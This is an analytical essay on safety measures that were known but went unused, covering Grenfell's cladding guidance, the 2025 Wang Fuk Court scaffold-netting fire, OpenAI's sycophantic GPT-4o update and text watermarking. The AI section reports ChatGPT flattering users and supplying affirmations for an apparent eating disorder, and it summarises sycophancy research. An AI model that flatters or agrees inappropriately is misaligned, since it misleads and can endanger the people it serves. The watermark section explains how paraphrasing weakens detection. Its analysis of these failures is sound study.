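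Sarah Colwell, who led the project, was shocked. She and her manager, Debbie Smith, understood that such panels were unsuitable for high-rise buildings. Yet in its September 2002 report to the department, BRE noted only that the panel had met Class 0, had done very badly in other tests, and might need "further consideration". Both scientists thought it was the department's job to decide what to do, but Anthony Burd, the official who received the results, thought BRE should explain what they meant.

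Neither BRE nor the department told the manufacturers of the seven failed products about the results or reported the products to trading standards officers, and Burd confirmed that nobody had informed ministers. The department did not publish the results until after the Inquiry had begun its investigations. The panel led by Moore-Bick considered whether officials had suppressed the results, but found no evidence of a deliberate decision to ignore a known danger. It thought officials had shelved the research and then forgotten it. This is plausible, because the department did not produce the results even straight after the Grenfell fire, when they would have been useful to it.

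### Lakanal House and the coroner's advice

In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a tower block in south London, killed six people. Unusually, it spread downwards as well as up. The department stopped BRE's investigation early, partly because the police and the London Fire Brigade were also investigating. But they were examining what had happened in the building, and the department could not count on them to judge whether its guidance was adequate.

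BRE then tested the panels for the police and found that they reached only Class 3 for the spread of flame, which was too poor for Class 0. In December the fire brigade's commissioner asked the government to tell housing providers to check their high-rise blocks for similar panels. Sir Ken Knight, the government's chief fire adviser, replied that there was not enough information to justify a general alert. The department instead wrote to councils to remind them of the guidance, but did not ask them to inspect anything.

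The inquests took place in early 2013. An expert witness said that the panels under the bedroom windows needed 30 minutes of fire resistance, then said 120 minutes, and the next day said none. The coroner called Approved Document B "a most difficult document to use". In March she advised the department to clarify its guidance on the spread of fire over outside walls, in words ordinary builders could understand. The jury had found that the fire would have spread between two of the flats even if the panels had been Class 0, which should have raised doubts about the rating.

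Brian Martin, the official who knew the guidance best, had told the inquests that it needed no revision, though weeks earlier he had told a colleague that people had to read the document two or three times to work out what it meant. He then drafted most of the advice to ministers on how to answer the coroner. He blamed her criticism largely on the confused expert and recommended a complete review that would produce a new edition in 2016 or 2017. Ministers never received the option of quickly rewriting the section on outside walls, as the coroner had asked.

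The Secretary of State, Eric Pickles, later told the Inquiry that he had tried to speed up the work, but the Inquiry found no record of an objection. Pickles thought he had accepted the coroner's recommendation, but in June 2014 Martin told a junior minister that the department had rejected it. By mid-2016, when the Grenfell refurbishment was complete, the department had not significantly clarified the document.

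### Why Class 0 survived

Class 0 remained in place because the guidance was unclear, and officials and builders understood it differently. Burd and Martin believed that polyethylene-cored panels on a tall building would break the Building Regulations, whatever the rating of their surface. They pointed to a general warning about combustible materials, and officials saw no need to ban panels they already considered illegal. But a diagram in the guidance showed Class 0 surfaces as acceptable above 18 metres, and many builders treated the guidance as a set of rules, so they had no reason to avoid the panels.

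The 2006 edition made this worse. After a fire in 2005 at The Edge, a tower block in Salford with polystyrene-cored panels, Martin proposed extending the limit on combustible insulation to "any other material" in the ventilated cavity. He and Burd decided that this would rule out too many products. After the public consultation, they instead added the words "filler material", intending them to cover the cores of panels. They did not define the term or announce the change. They also dropped a clear warning that a wall could be dangerous even if its surface met the standard.

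Commercial interests probably played a part. In 2002 the department had to match British ratings to the new European ones. In a study it had commissioned, 31 of 35 Class 0 products reached European Class B or better, but one reached only Class C, two Class D and one Class E. The department accepted Class B as the counterpart of Class 0, a compromise between safety and disruption to the market, and kept the British rating alongside it. It expected the two ratings to overlap for about three years, but the overlap lasted until December 2018. In 2003 a warning about the limits of the small-scale tests was removed from BR 135, the companion document to BS 8414, and the Inquiry thought commercial considerations had probably influenced that decision too.

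From January 2011, as part of a deregulation campaign, the government required departments to remove one regulation for every new one, then two from 2013 and three from 2016. Guidance could count as regulation under this rule. Parts of the campaign left out fire safety, so the policy did not forbid a revision of Approved Document B, but it changed what officials thought ministers wanted to hear. Martin conceded that a line about the "disruptive effect" of a review on the construction industry might have been there to win the Secretary of State's approval. This pressure helps to explain the delay after 2013, but not the department's earlier decisions to keep Class 0 in 1992, 2000, 2002 and 2006.

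The later decisions all relied on Martin. He had been a carpenter, a site manager and a building control officer, and had no qualifications in fire engineering. He joined BRE in 1999 and soon began splitting his time between BRE and the department, which he joined full-time in 2008. He helped write the guidance, the pass criteria for the large test and the answer to its critics. His managers turned to him for technical advice, and when Richard Harral became head of technical policy in 2014, he appears to have learned from Martin what the department had promised the coroner. A mistake by Martin could therefore pass through several levels of approval without anyone checking it independently.

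Blaming him for all of it would be unfair, because the department chose to depend on one person, and someone else drafted the submission that contained the worst omissions in the advice to Raynsford.

### Did nobody know, or did nobody act?

One explanation for the disaster, supported by a good deal of evidence, is that nobody knew all the relevant facts. Martin told the Inquiry that he had never seen Connolly's 1994 report. In 2000 BRE printed a price for polyethylene-cored panels in a review of the cladding market, yet its staff and Burd said they had not known that tall buildings used them. Most of the design witnesses at Grenfell did not know how the walls were supposed to comply, and Arconic had withheld its worst test results from the people who might have used them.

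The other explanation is that several parties knew enough and failed to act. Colwell and Smith knew from 2001 that the panels were unsuitable for high-rise buildings. Burd knew that the test had produced a fierce, fast fire. Martin had heard about the test from Colwell. He admitted that he should probably have connected Class 0 with the 2012 fires in the United Arab Emirates, in which composite panels burned ferociously. The Inquiry concluded that by 2016 the department was well aware of the risk from combustible cladding and had failed to act on what it knew.

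Scattered knowledge explains the failures in the refurbishment better than it explains the department's conduct. But even an architect or contractor who had never heard of Knowsley Heights would have found a serious problem by asking what was inside the panels and whether anyone had fire-tested that wall. The department had far more information and the power to change the guidance. Its officials may have forgotten the 2001 test, but they could not have overlooked a select committee and a coroner who had both told them to look at the same few pages of that guidance.

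Better guidance might not have been enough. Polyethylene-cored panels could appear to satisfy the diagram in Approved Document B, so a clear ban would have removed the main excuse for using them. But the insulation at Grenfell did not meet even the existing guidance, and neither the design team nor building control stopped it from being installed.

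## Wang Fuk Court: a fire rule that existed and was not enforced

On 26 November 2025 a fire spread through seven of the eight towers at Wang Fuk Court, a subsidised housing estate in Hong Kong's Tai Po district. The fire burned for about 43 hours, killed 168 people and left nearly 5,000 without homes. Contractors had covered the towers in bamboo scaffolding and netting for a renovation costing HK$336 million (about US$43 million).

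At Grenfell, officials and builders had understood the cladding guidance differently. Hong Kong already had a flame-retardant standard for scaffold netting in a code of practice, and contractors could easily buy netting that met it. Officials checked the netting at Wang Fuk Court more than once without realising that much of it would burn.

An independent committee led by High Court judge David Lok heard 80 witnesses and wrote a report of more than 1,000 pages, which the government published on 29 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong leader John Lee apologises for deadly Tai Po fire* (2026), the committee held the main contractor, Prestige Construction & Engineering, and the project consultant, Will Power Architects, primarily responsible. It held four government departments partly responsible and found that complaints about fire hazards "fell into a vacuum". The committee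 lacked the legal powers of a full public inquiry. The government blacked out passages that might affect the criminal trials and promised to publish them after the trials, according to the Hong Kong Information Services Department's *政府公開大埔火災獨立委員會報告* (2026).

### How a small fire reached the roof

The fire began at or before 2.43 pm on a first-floor platform of one tower, Wang Cheong House. Investigators found cigarette butts among the rubbish there and thought a smouldering cigarette had probably set fire to discarded cardboard, but they had no direct proof (The Standard's *Wang Fuk Court fire spread four floors in two minutes inquiry hears*). The platform was in a recess in the outside wall, and the recess acted as a chimney.

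At about 2.58 pm the netting caught fire. Apps (2026) writes in *It could send several hundred people to their deaths*, an account of the committee's report, that the flames then reached the roof in less than a minute, with a top speed of 10 metres per second, and gives a speed of eight metres per minute for Grenfell. Comparing a top speed with an ordinary one exaggerates the difference. But a 31-storey block is roughly 85 to 90 metres tall, so the fire must have averaged at least 85 metres per minute, about ten times the Grenfell figure. A fire service investigator told the committee that the fire had taken two minutes to climb from the fourth floor to the eighth. Both accounts can be right only if that slower climb came before the faster one to the roof.

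Richard Yuen, a fire engineering expert at City University of Hong Kong, tested how the netting affected the fire's spread. His team built a full-scale, three-storey copy of part of Wang Cheong House and compared four types of mesh. In one test they combined untreated canvas with netting from Wang Chi House, the only tower that escaped the fire, and the flames spread across the entire scaffold. Fire-retardant materials greatly reduced the spread (RTHK's *Scaffolding materials fuelled rapid fire spread* (2026)).

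The Standard reported that Yuen agreed compliant nets might have prevented the disaster. Fire service commander To Chi-wing made a more limited claim, telling the committee that the fire would have been "much smaller". Yuen could not establish how much combustible material had been lying around Wang Cheong House, so we cannot tell from the tests which of them was closer to the truth.

The contractors had also weakened other protections. They had sealed windows with plastic foam boards, which drip burning material when they catch fire and can ignite the flats below. They also removed staircase windows so that workers could step out onto the scaffolding, and covered the openings with boards. According to Apps, smoke filled both staircases of Wang Cheong House almost as soon as the netting caught fire. In Yuen's tests, wooden and aluminium composite panels burned through, while fire-rated glass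 kept the staircase at 30 to 40°C.

A Labour Department officer defended the openings because workers could escape through them if the scaffolding collapsed. A more senior colleague disagreed and said workers could reach the scaffolding in many other ways.

Fire hydrants and hoses were turned off too. Contractors could turn them off for two weeks, but they kept applying for extensions and left them off for months (RTHK, *Contractors knew mesh netting was substandard*, 2026). When firefighters arrived, their commanders did not know which safety systems were disabled and had no official guidelines for evacuating a building whose alarms had failed (Shi, *Fire commanders admit to evacuation gaps with inactive alarms*, 2026).

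### Why the netting changed

Typhoons in July and September 2025 badly damaged the original netting. A subcontractor reported that Prestige then told it to buy cheaper netting that was not fire-retardant (Shi 2026, *Tai Po fire Independent Committee hears of ignored warnings*). According to Domino Theory, Prestige sent residents a notice about repairing the netting but did not mention the cheaper material.

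A few days after the fire, Danny Woo, head of Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission, said the evidence suggested that the suspects had bought 2,300 rolls of substandard netting at HK$54 each, enough for all eight towers, while the same supplier sold compliant netting at HK$100 (The Standard's *Netting samples at Wang Fuk Court fail fire retardant tests*). On those figures, the substitution saved HK$105,800 (about US$13,600), or 0.03% of the cost of the renovation.

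In October, a scaffolding fire in another district apparently made the suspects worry about spot checks. Woo said they then bought 115 rolls of compliant netting, just under 5% of the combined purchases, and put it up in selected places to pass inspections.

Fire-retardant netting therefore meets all four conditions for a known but unused safety technique. It worked in tests, it was cheap, and much of the estate did not have it. The small purchase in October suggests the buyers knew the difference between the two products. After the fire started, the subcontractor sent a voice message proposing that people coordinate their statements "because the nets we used weren't fire-retardant".

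### Checks that did not test the installed netting

After Prestige replaced the netting, the Labour Department asked for a test report, and Prestige resubmitted the one from 2024. Lam Sau-ching, then a divisional safety officer, testified that staff checked the result but not the date, and that they lacked the expertise to tell whether such a report was genuine (Shi (2026), in *Tai Po fire hearing identifies areas for improvement in safety, regulations*).

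The department knew that the netting was new, so the report's old date should have led someone to ask whether the report covered it. Kingspan had similarly used a test of its old foam to sell a new one. An old date alone does not prove that netting is unsafe, because a manufacturer can sell the same product for years.

A more recent report might not have helped. Authorities suspected that contractors at two other projects had used forged documents to show that their netting had passed (RTHK (2025)). Even a genuine certificate shows only that the sample tested in the laboratory met the standard, so checking the netting on a building requires testing a piece cut from it.

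The residents could not rely on their own consultant either. Kong Cheung-fat, a member of the owners' management committee, repeatedly asked Will Power whether the netting was flame-retardant. The firm told him an inspection had found no problems, but it never produced a certificate (China Daily (2026)). Prosecutors allege that Will Power falsely claimed its registered inspector was carrying out his legal duties on 86 projects, including this one (ICAC (2026)).

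The Independent Checking Unit, the part of the Housing Bureau that oversaw building work on the estate, did inspect some netting. But it told Prestige beforehand, and Prestige immediately told the subcontractor to order fire-retardant netting for delivery before the inspection. On 28 October 2025 an inspector held a cigarette lighter to a piece of netting. It caught fire after about 15 seconds and burned for about 10 more until someone blew it out, yet the inspectors apparently believed it was fire-retardant. The contractor and the owners' corporation later submitted their own videos of the test, which seemed to leave out the footage of the netting burning.

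Sampling after the fire showed that test results can depend on where inspectors take samples. The first netting samples, from the ground floor of Wang Chi House, met the standard. Officers then collected netting from 20 locations, including places that firefighters had to climb to reach, and seven samples failed. A government chemist later told the committee that all the mesh samples had failed, although age or fire had damaged some of them.

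Even the lower failure rate would have been easy to detect with random sampling. If 35% of the netting on an estate is untreated, five randomly chosen pieces have about an 88% chance of including at least one untreated piece (1 − 0.65⁵). But an inspector who takes all five from the ground floor, where the contractor has hung the treated netting, may never find the problem.

### Sixteen inspections and the Labour Department's defence

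Residents had been complaining about workers smoking since July 2024. The Labour Department inspected the site 16 times between then and November 2025, but its officers treated a complaint as "not justified" if they did not see anyone smoking during the visit. After the fire, police found more than 80 instances of illegal smoking in the contractor's chat groups. The Fire Services Department had told some complainants that smoking on the site was outside its jurisdiction. Complaints about the foam boards also went from one department to another.

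The Labour Department defended its work soon after the fire, The Standard reported. It had told a resident in October 2024 that the nets were mainly to limit how far objects could fall, and that the site regulations it enforced set no flame-retardant standard for them. It also called the fire risk "relatively low", and later said it meant only that nobody was welding or doing similar hot work outside the building. In December 2024 it told the resident that its staff had reviewed the netting's certificates and that the netting met the code of practice. The 16 inspections led to six improvement notices and three prosecutions, all over unsafe work at height. After the last visit, six days before the fire, the department reminded the contractor in writing to take fire precautions.

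Some of this defence is reasonable. Falls are a serious danger on scaffolding, and the inspectors acted to prevent them. The certificates they saw in 2024 may also have been accurate for the original netting. But this does not excuse accepting the 2024 report again after the netting had changed. If fire safety was outside the department's powers, it needed to make sure that another department was dealing with the complaints.

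The government's lawyer, Jenkin Suen, acknowledged some weaknesses in the system but argued that contractors and professionals had abused it and betrayed the trust placed in them. Victor Dawes, the committee's lead lawyer, agreed that the companies deserved the strongest condemnation, but said the government had relied on an "honour system" that assumed registered professionals would act in good faith (Wong (2026), in *Tai Po fire*). "When faced with dishonest bad actors, the entire system collapsed," he told the committee (ABC News (2026), *Substandard work and evasion of oversight helped fuel deadly Hong Kong fire*). Dawes has the better argument, since inspectors exist partly to catch contractors who lie.

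### The cost and limits of stricter rules

Yuen opposed a rule that would allow only incombustible materials in large renovations. He told the committee that reducing the risk to zero "would require a huge price", and that even fire-retardant mesh and foam boards deteriorate over time (Wong (2026)). Cost does not excuse the untreated netting, because compliant netting cost only HK$46 more per roll. Deterioration is a reason to retest netting during long projects, since a piece that passed on delivery may fail a year later.

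Asif Usmani, another fire safety expert, warned against relying on fire-retardant nets at all. He said they have passed particular tests but are not necessarily safe in all circumstances, and cited the materials at Grenfell as an example. Hong Kong's building rules deal mostly with fires that start indoors, and permit combustible materials in temporary works because such works do not count as part of the building. Usmani called for a full review of the rules, with stricter requirements for high-rise buildings (The Standard's *Wang Fuk Court blaze deemed a systemic failure driven by architectural flaws*). In closing submissions in July 2026, the committee's legal team also recommended phasing out bamboo scaffolding (Ma (2026), in *Tai Po fire inquiry panel calls for bamboo scaffolding to be phased*).

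### Reforms made and reforms pending

The government changed the checks on netting within weeks. In early December 2025, after the suspected forgeries came to light, it ordered contractors across the city to take down their scaffold nets within three days (Chen, Sun and colleagues). In January 2026 the Construction Industry Council, an industry body, began supplying replacements for 418 projects under a three-stage testing system. The manufacturer tests the netting first, an independent laboratory tests samples when the netting arrives in Hong Kong, and the Buildings Department randomly inspects it after contractors put it up.

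The new nets cost about HK$170 each, up from HK$100, mainly because the laboratory needs so many samples (RTHK's *CIC starts distributing new fire-retardant nets* (2026)). If these nets are about the same size as the rolls at Wang Fuk Court, 2,300 of them would have cost about HK$267,000 more than the untreated netting, which is less than 0.1% of the cost of the renovation. The random inspections are the part of the system most likely to catch a contractor who swaps the netting later, if officials do not announce them in advance.

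When the committee's report came out, Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, apologised and announced the resignation of housing secretary Winnie Ho. The government replaced the Independent Checking Unit with a new Public Housing Building Control Section (Xinhua's *HKSAR gov't to push ahead with reforms* (2026)). Changing the unit's name will not by itself stop inspectors from giving advance notice or accepting a lighter test.

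Several larger reforms were still pending. *成立督導委員會 落實改革建議* (Hong Kong Information Services Department, 2026) describes government plans for a shared database of inspections, violations and convictions, and for an AI system to track complaints and flag repeated ones. These could help with complaints that no department takes up, but only if a particular official has to act on each warning. A new public body is due to start appointing building inspection consultants for owners in January 2027 and to run tenders for them within the following three months.

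The government also wants to make bid-rigging in major building maintenance a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The committee had found widespread bid-rigging in the industry, and prosecutors allege that fraud helped Prestige win the Wang Fuk Court contract. The proposed law could make it harder for dishonest firms to win contracts, but officials would still need to test the netting. When the government announced the plan in October 2026, it had not yet consulted on the bill or put it before the legislature.

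## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after four days.

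The inspectors at Wang Fuk Court had a test for dangerous netting but carried it out badly. OpenAI checked the update in several ways, but none of the checks measured sycophancy, even though researchers had published tests for it 18 months earlier.

### What researchers knew before 2025

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model tells users what they want to hear. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measures "inappropriate agreement", where a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

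In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that models trained on human ratings might learn to produce flawed answers that appeal to the raters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the problem in five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4. They used four tests:

- They asked for feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, and varied whether the user claimed to like it.
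- They asked a factual question and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- They asked a question while tentatively suggesting a wrong answer.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet.

All five assistants adjusted their answers to please the user. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user objected. A wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by up to 27%, and GPT-4's accuracy fell the least. The assistants could identify all 15 poets when asked directly, but they often repeated the user's error when the user named the wrong poet.

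Sharma and colleagues published their code and test questions in October 2023. A developer could ask a model the same questions before and after an update to see whether it had become more sycophantic, even without deciding how much sycophancy was acceptable.

### How OpenAI trained and checked the update

OpenAI explained the episode twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison found this explanation thin, but he compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), to the reports that good engineers write after a service breaks down (Willison, 2025). Almost everything known about OpenAI's decision comes from these two accounts by the company itself.

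OpenAI trained the update with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

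Each change had looked useful when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

The finished model then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
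| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt it was "slightly" off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
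| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning that a model had to pass them before release. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations were aimed mostly at malicious users, so they could easily miss sycophancy toward an ordinary user who wanted praise for a bad plan.

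OpenAI's managers chose the good metrics over the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

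### Why good ratings outweighed the testers' doubts

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to judge whether users were better off. A model that had learned to flatter users would therefore do well in both the training and the test.

Users also rate an answer right after reading it. Someone who asks whether to leave a steady job for a hopeless business may enjoy an enthusiastic reply today and regret following it in six months. Average ratings also hide rare harms. If 98 conversations in 100 become slightly more pleasant and the other two encourage a delusion, the average rating will probably rise, especially since a deluded user may be delighted with the answer.

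The testers had much less evidence to weigh against these numbers. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but the testers did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. A manager who held back the update would have had to justify the delay with little more than the testers' impressions. A sycophancy score clearly worse than the previous version's would have been much harder to dismiss.

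Training on ratings is less certain to produce flattery by itself than OpenAI's explanation might suggest. Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers for which people had chosen a favourite. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and calculated which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, as no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers. But reinforcement learning rewards the same small preference repeatedly. When the researchers selected answers more strongly for predicted human approval, some forms of sycophancy increased, though others fell.

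Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker pattern in three collections of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but often the user was right. The margin depended heavily on who was choosing. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, people on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two answers, favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. For the same kind of claims, annotators in Community Alignment, which recruits in five countries to study differences in values, favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

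ChatGPT's thumbs-up data probably resembles Chatbot Arena's more closely, because in both, ordinary users judge answers to their own questions. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but these figures do not prove it.

Training a model to have well-meant qualities can also make it more sycophantic. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's personality to be "supportive", and acknowledged that this could have unintended side effects. The Meta researchers had an AI judge score a small model's answers for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. Another AI model wrote the judge's instructions, which for supportiveness included rewarding answers that "validate their views". After training, models rewarded for these qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite. The researchers deliberately picked 20 qualities likely to cause trouble, so the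 experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in commercial products.

### What OpenAI changed and what later tests found

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good and the evidence of a problem was hard to quantify. It planned to give hands-on testers more influence, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

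These promises address the weaknesses in the April decision quite directly. But outsiders cannot watch OpenAI's release meetings, so they have to judge whether the company is keeping its promises mainly by how later models behave.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from five companies on 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Such a wide range on identical messages suggests that heavy sycophancy is avoidable. The models also gave in more often to the users who most needed correction. They agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

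When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by seven percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A developer that tests a model without stored information about the user could therefore underestimate how sycophantic the product will be.

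The profiles and messages were artificial, so these percentages do not measure how often real users receive such answers. The newest OpenAI model in the comparison was GPT-5.2, and the company had released GPT-5.5 by April 2026. The study still shows that sycophancy remained common in some widely used models after OpenAI publicly explained how it had missed the problem.

### The states' lawsuits

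On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which also names chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant, alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy as a feature to "manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations", regardless of truth or safety. Forty-two attorneys general jointly subpoenaed the company on 12 June for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

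Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system is perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. It also wants industry-wide policies. The company points to break reminders and to protections for teenagers against material on self-harm and violence (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026)).

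These remain allegations, and only some concern the April update. Florida applies OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o became "overly supportive but disingenuous" to the model in general, but OpenAI was describing only that update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whom Florida lists as a victim of GPT-4o, died more than a week before the update came out. Florida's claim that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week is about the original launch of GPT-4o in 2024.

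Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That count is weak evidence of sycophancy, because many of those users may have been right.

Intent will probably be the hardest allegation to prove. OpenAI's accounts support the claim that it trained ChatGPT to please users and gave their approval too much weight, but not that it wanted the chatbot to encourage delusions. The company also withdrew an update that users had seemed to like. The subpoena may produce internal records, which could change this assessment.

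### Was a sycophancy test known but unused?

OpenAI left out a known safety technique, which was to test for sycophancy before release. This technique clearly meets two of the four criteria for one that is known but unused. It was available, since the 2023 questions were public and OpenAI already ran many other evaluations. OpenAI has also confirmed that it released the product without such a test.

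The evidence that such a test works is good but incomplete. The 2023 questions detected sycophancy in all five assistants, including an earlier OpenAI model. But OpenAI has not reported how the April update would have scored on them, and a model could conceivably pass a test with questions about poets and still praise a user's delusions.

OpenAI as a company knew about the problem, since it had instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how they should behave. It is less clear whether the managers who approved the update knew that ready-made tests for sycophancy existed. On balance, the sycophancy test qualifies as a known safety technique, though less clearly than the fire-retardant netting at Wang Fuk Court.

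OpenAI could have kept the previous version of ChatGPT in place until it had investigated the testers' doubts. This was simpler than a reliable cure for sycophancy, which would not count as a known safety technique because nobody had shown one to work across products in April 2025.

The comparison with Grenfell is weaker in other ways. Kingspan's managers had seen their new foam burn in a large test and kept selling it, and Arconic withheld its worst result from the certifier. As far as anyone outside the company knows, OpenAI had no failed sycophancy test to hide. It reversed the release within days and published an unflattering account of the episode within another week. British officials had left warnings about cladding unresolved for years.

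Some of that speed came from the technology, since a developer can replace a model on its own servers in a day, and some came from luck, since this model's flattery was so obvious that users noticed it almost immediately. A smaller shift might have lasted for months. The version restored by the rollback also had problems. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside critique, ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before the April update made matters much worse.

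## Text watermarks and misuse classifiers: one withheld, one deployed

OpenAI had no sycophancy score to consult when it released its April 2025 update, but it knew far more about text watermarks. By 2024 it had built a watermark for ChatGPT's answers, studied its accuracy and asked users how they would react. It left the watermark out of the product until European law required one in 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, deployed classifiers that block help with weapons, even though they use extra computing power and refuse some requests.

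One popular explanation for missing safeguards is that competition leads AI companies to adopt only the cheap ones. We can test that explanation with these two cases because the companies had evidence about both the benefits and the costs.

### How a green-list watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers cannot see it, but software with the right key can find it. A teacher could use it to check whether a model wrote an essay, or a social media platform to spot mass-produced propaganda.

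A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, then picks one partly at random, favouring high scores. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a simple way to hide a pattern in these picks. Before each pick, a random number generator divides the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list", based on a secret key and the text just before. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often. It can still pick a red one when no green one fits.

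Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens in a passage. A person writing without the key hits green tokens only by chance. The test compares the two:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, g is the number that are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Each token in unmarked text has a probability γ of being green, so the expected number of green tokens is γT. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies by chance. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations between the actual count and the expected one.

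If a quarter of the vocabulary is on the green list, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. A passage with 80 green tokens would have z = 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. The 2023 paper counts any z above 4 as a detection, a threshold that unmarked text crosses about 3 times in 100,000.

The table shows what happens to the same watermark in a shorter passage and after a paraphrase.

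| Passage | Tokens (T) | Green tokens (g) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 80 | 4.9 |
| Short extract with the same share of green tokens | 50 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Original after someone replaces half the tokens | 200 | 65 | 2.4 |

In the paraphrased passage, the 100 surviving tokens include 40 green ones, and the 100 new ones include about 25 by chance. Neither altered passage reaches the threshold. A real paraphrase would probably weaken the watermark more, because the lists depend on neighbouring words, so changing one word can also change whether the next one counts as green.

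The person running the test can limit false alarms by choosing a high threshold. Missed watermarks are harder to control because they depend on how predictable the text is (*BiMark*, 2025). After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so there is no alternative word that could carry the watermark. Mathematics and code contain many such places.

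OpenAI's method, proposed in 2022 by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at the company, leaves the model's scores unchanged and uses the key to replace the random numbers that determine which words it picks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this approach to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi instead of dice. The players would notice no difference, but someone with a record of the moves could work out that they came from pi. A green list, by contrast, favours some words over others and can slightly change what the model writes. Both methods are less reliable on short or paraphrased passages, because detection needs many of the model's original word choices.

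### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a working text watermark it was not using. Insiders described it as 99.9% effective given enough text, according to The Decoder. The newspaper also reported on two OpenAI surveys from April 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2024). People around the world supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. But 69% of ChatGPT users thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

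A text watermark would give the public a way to find out what a machine had written, but it would put ChatGPT's users at risk of accusations, deserved or not.

OpenAI replied on 4 August in an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), without mentioning lost users. It confirmed that the watermark was highly accurate and could survive local changes such as paraphrasing, but translating the text or rewording all of it with another model could defeat the watermark. OpenAI also feared that watermarks would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. It had prioritised marking images, audio and video, which it said were widely considered riskier.

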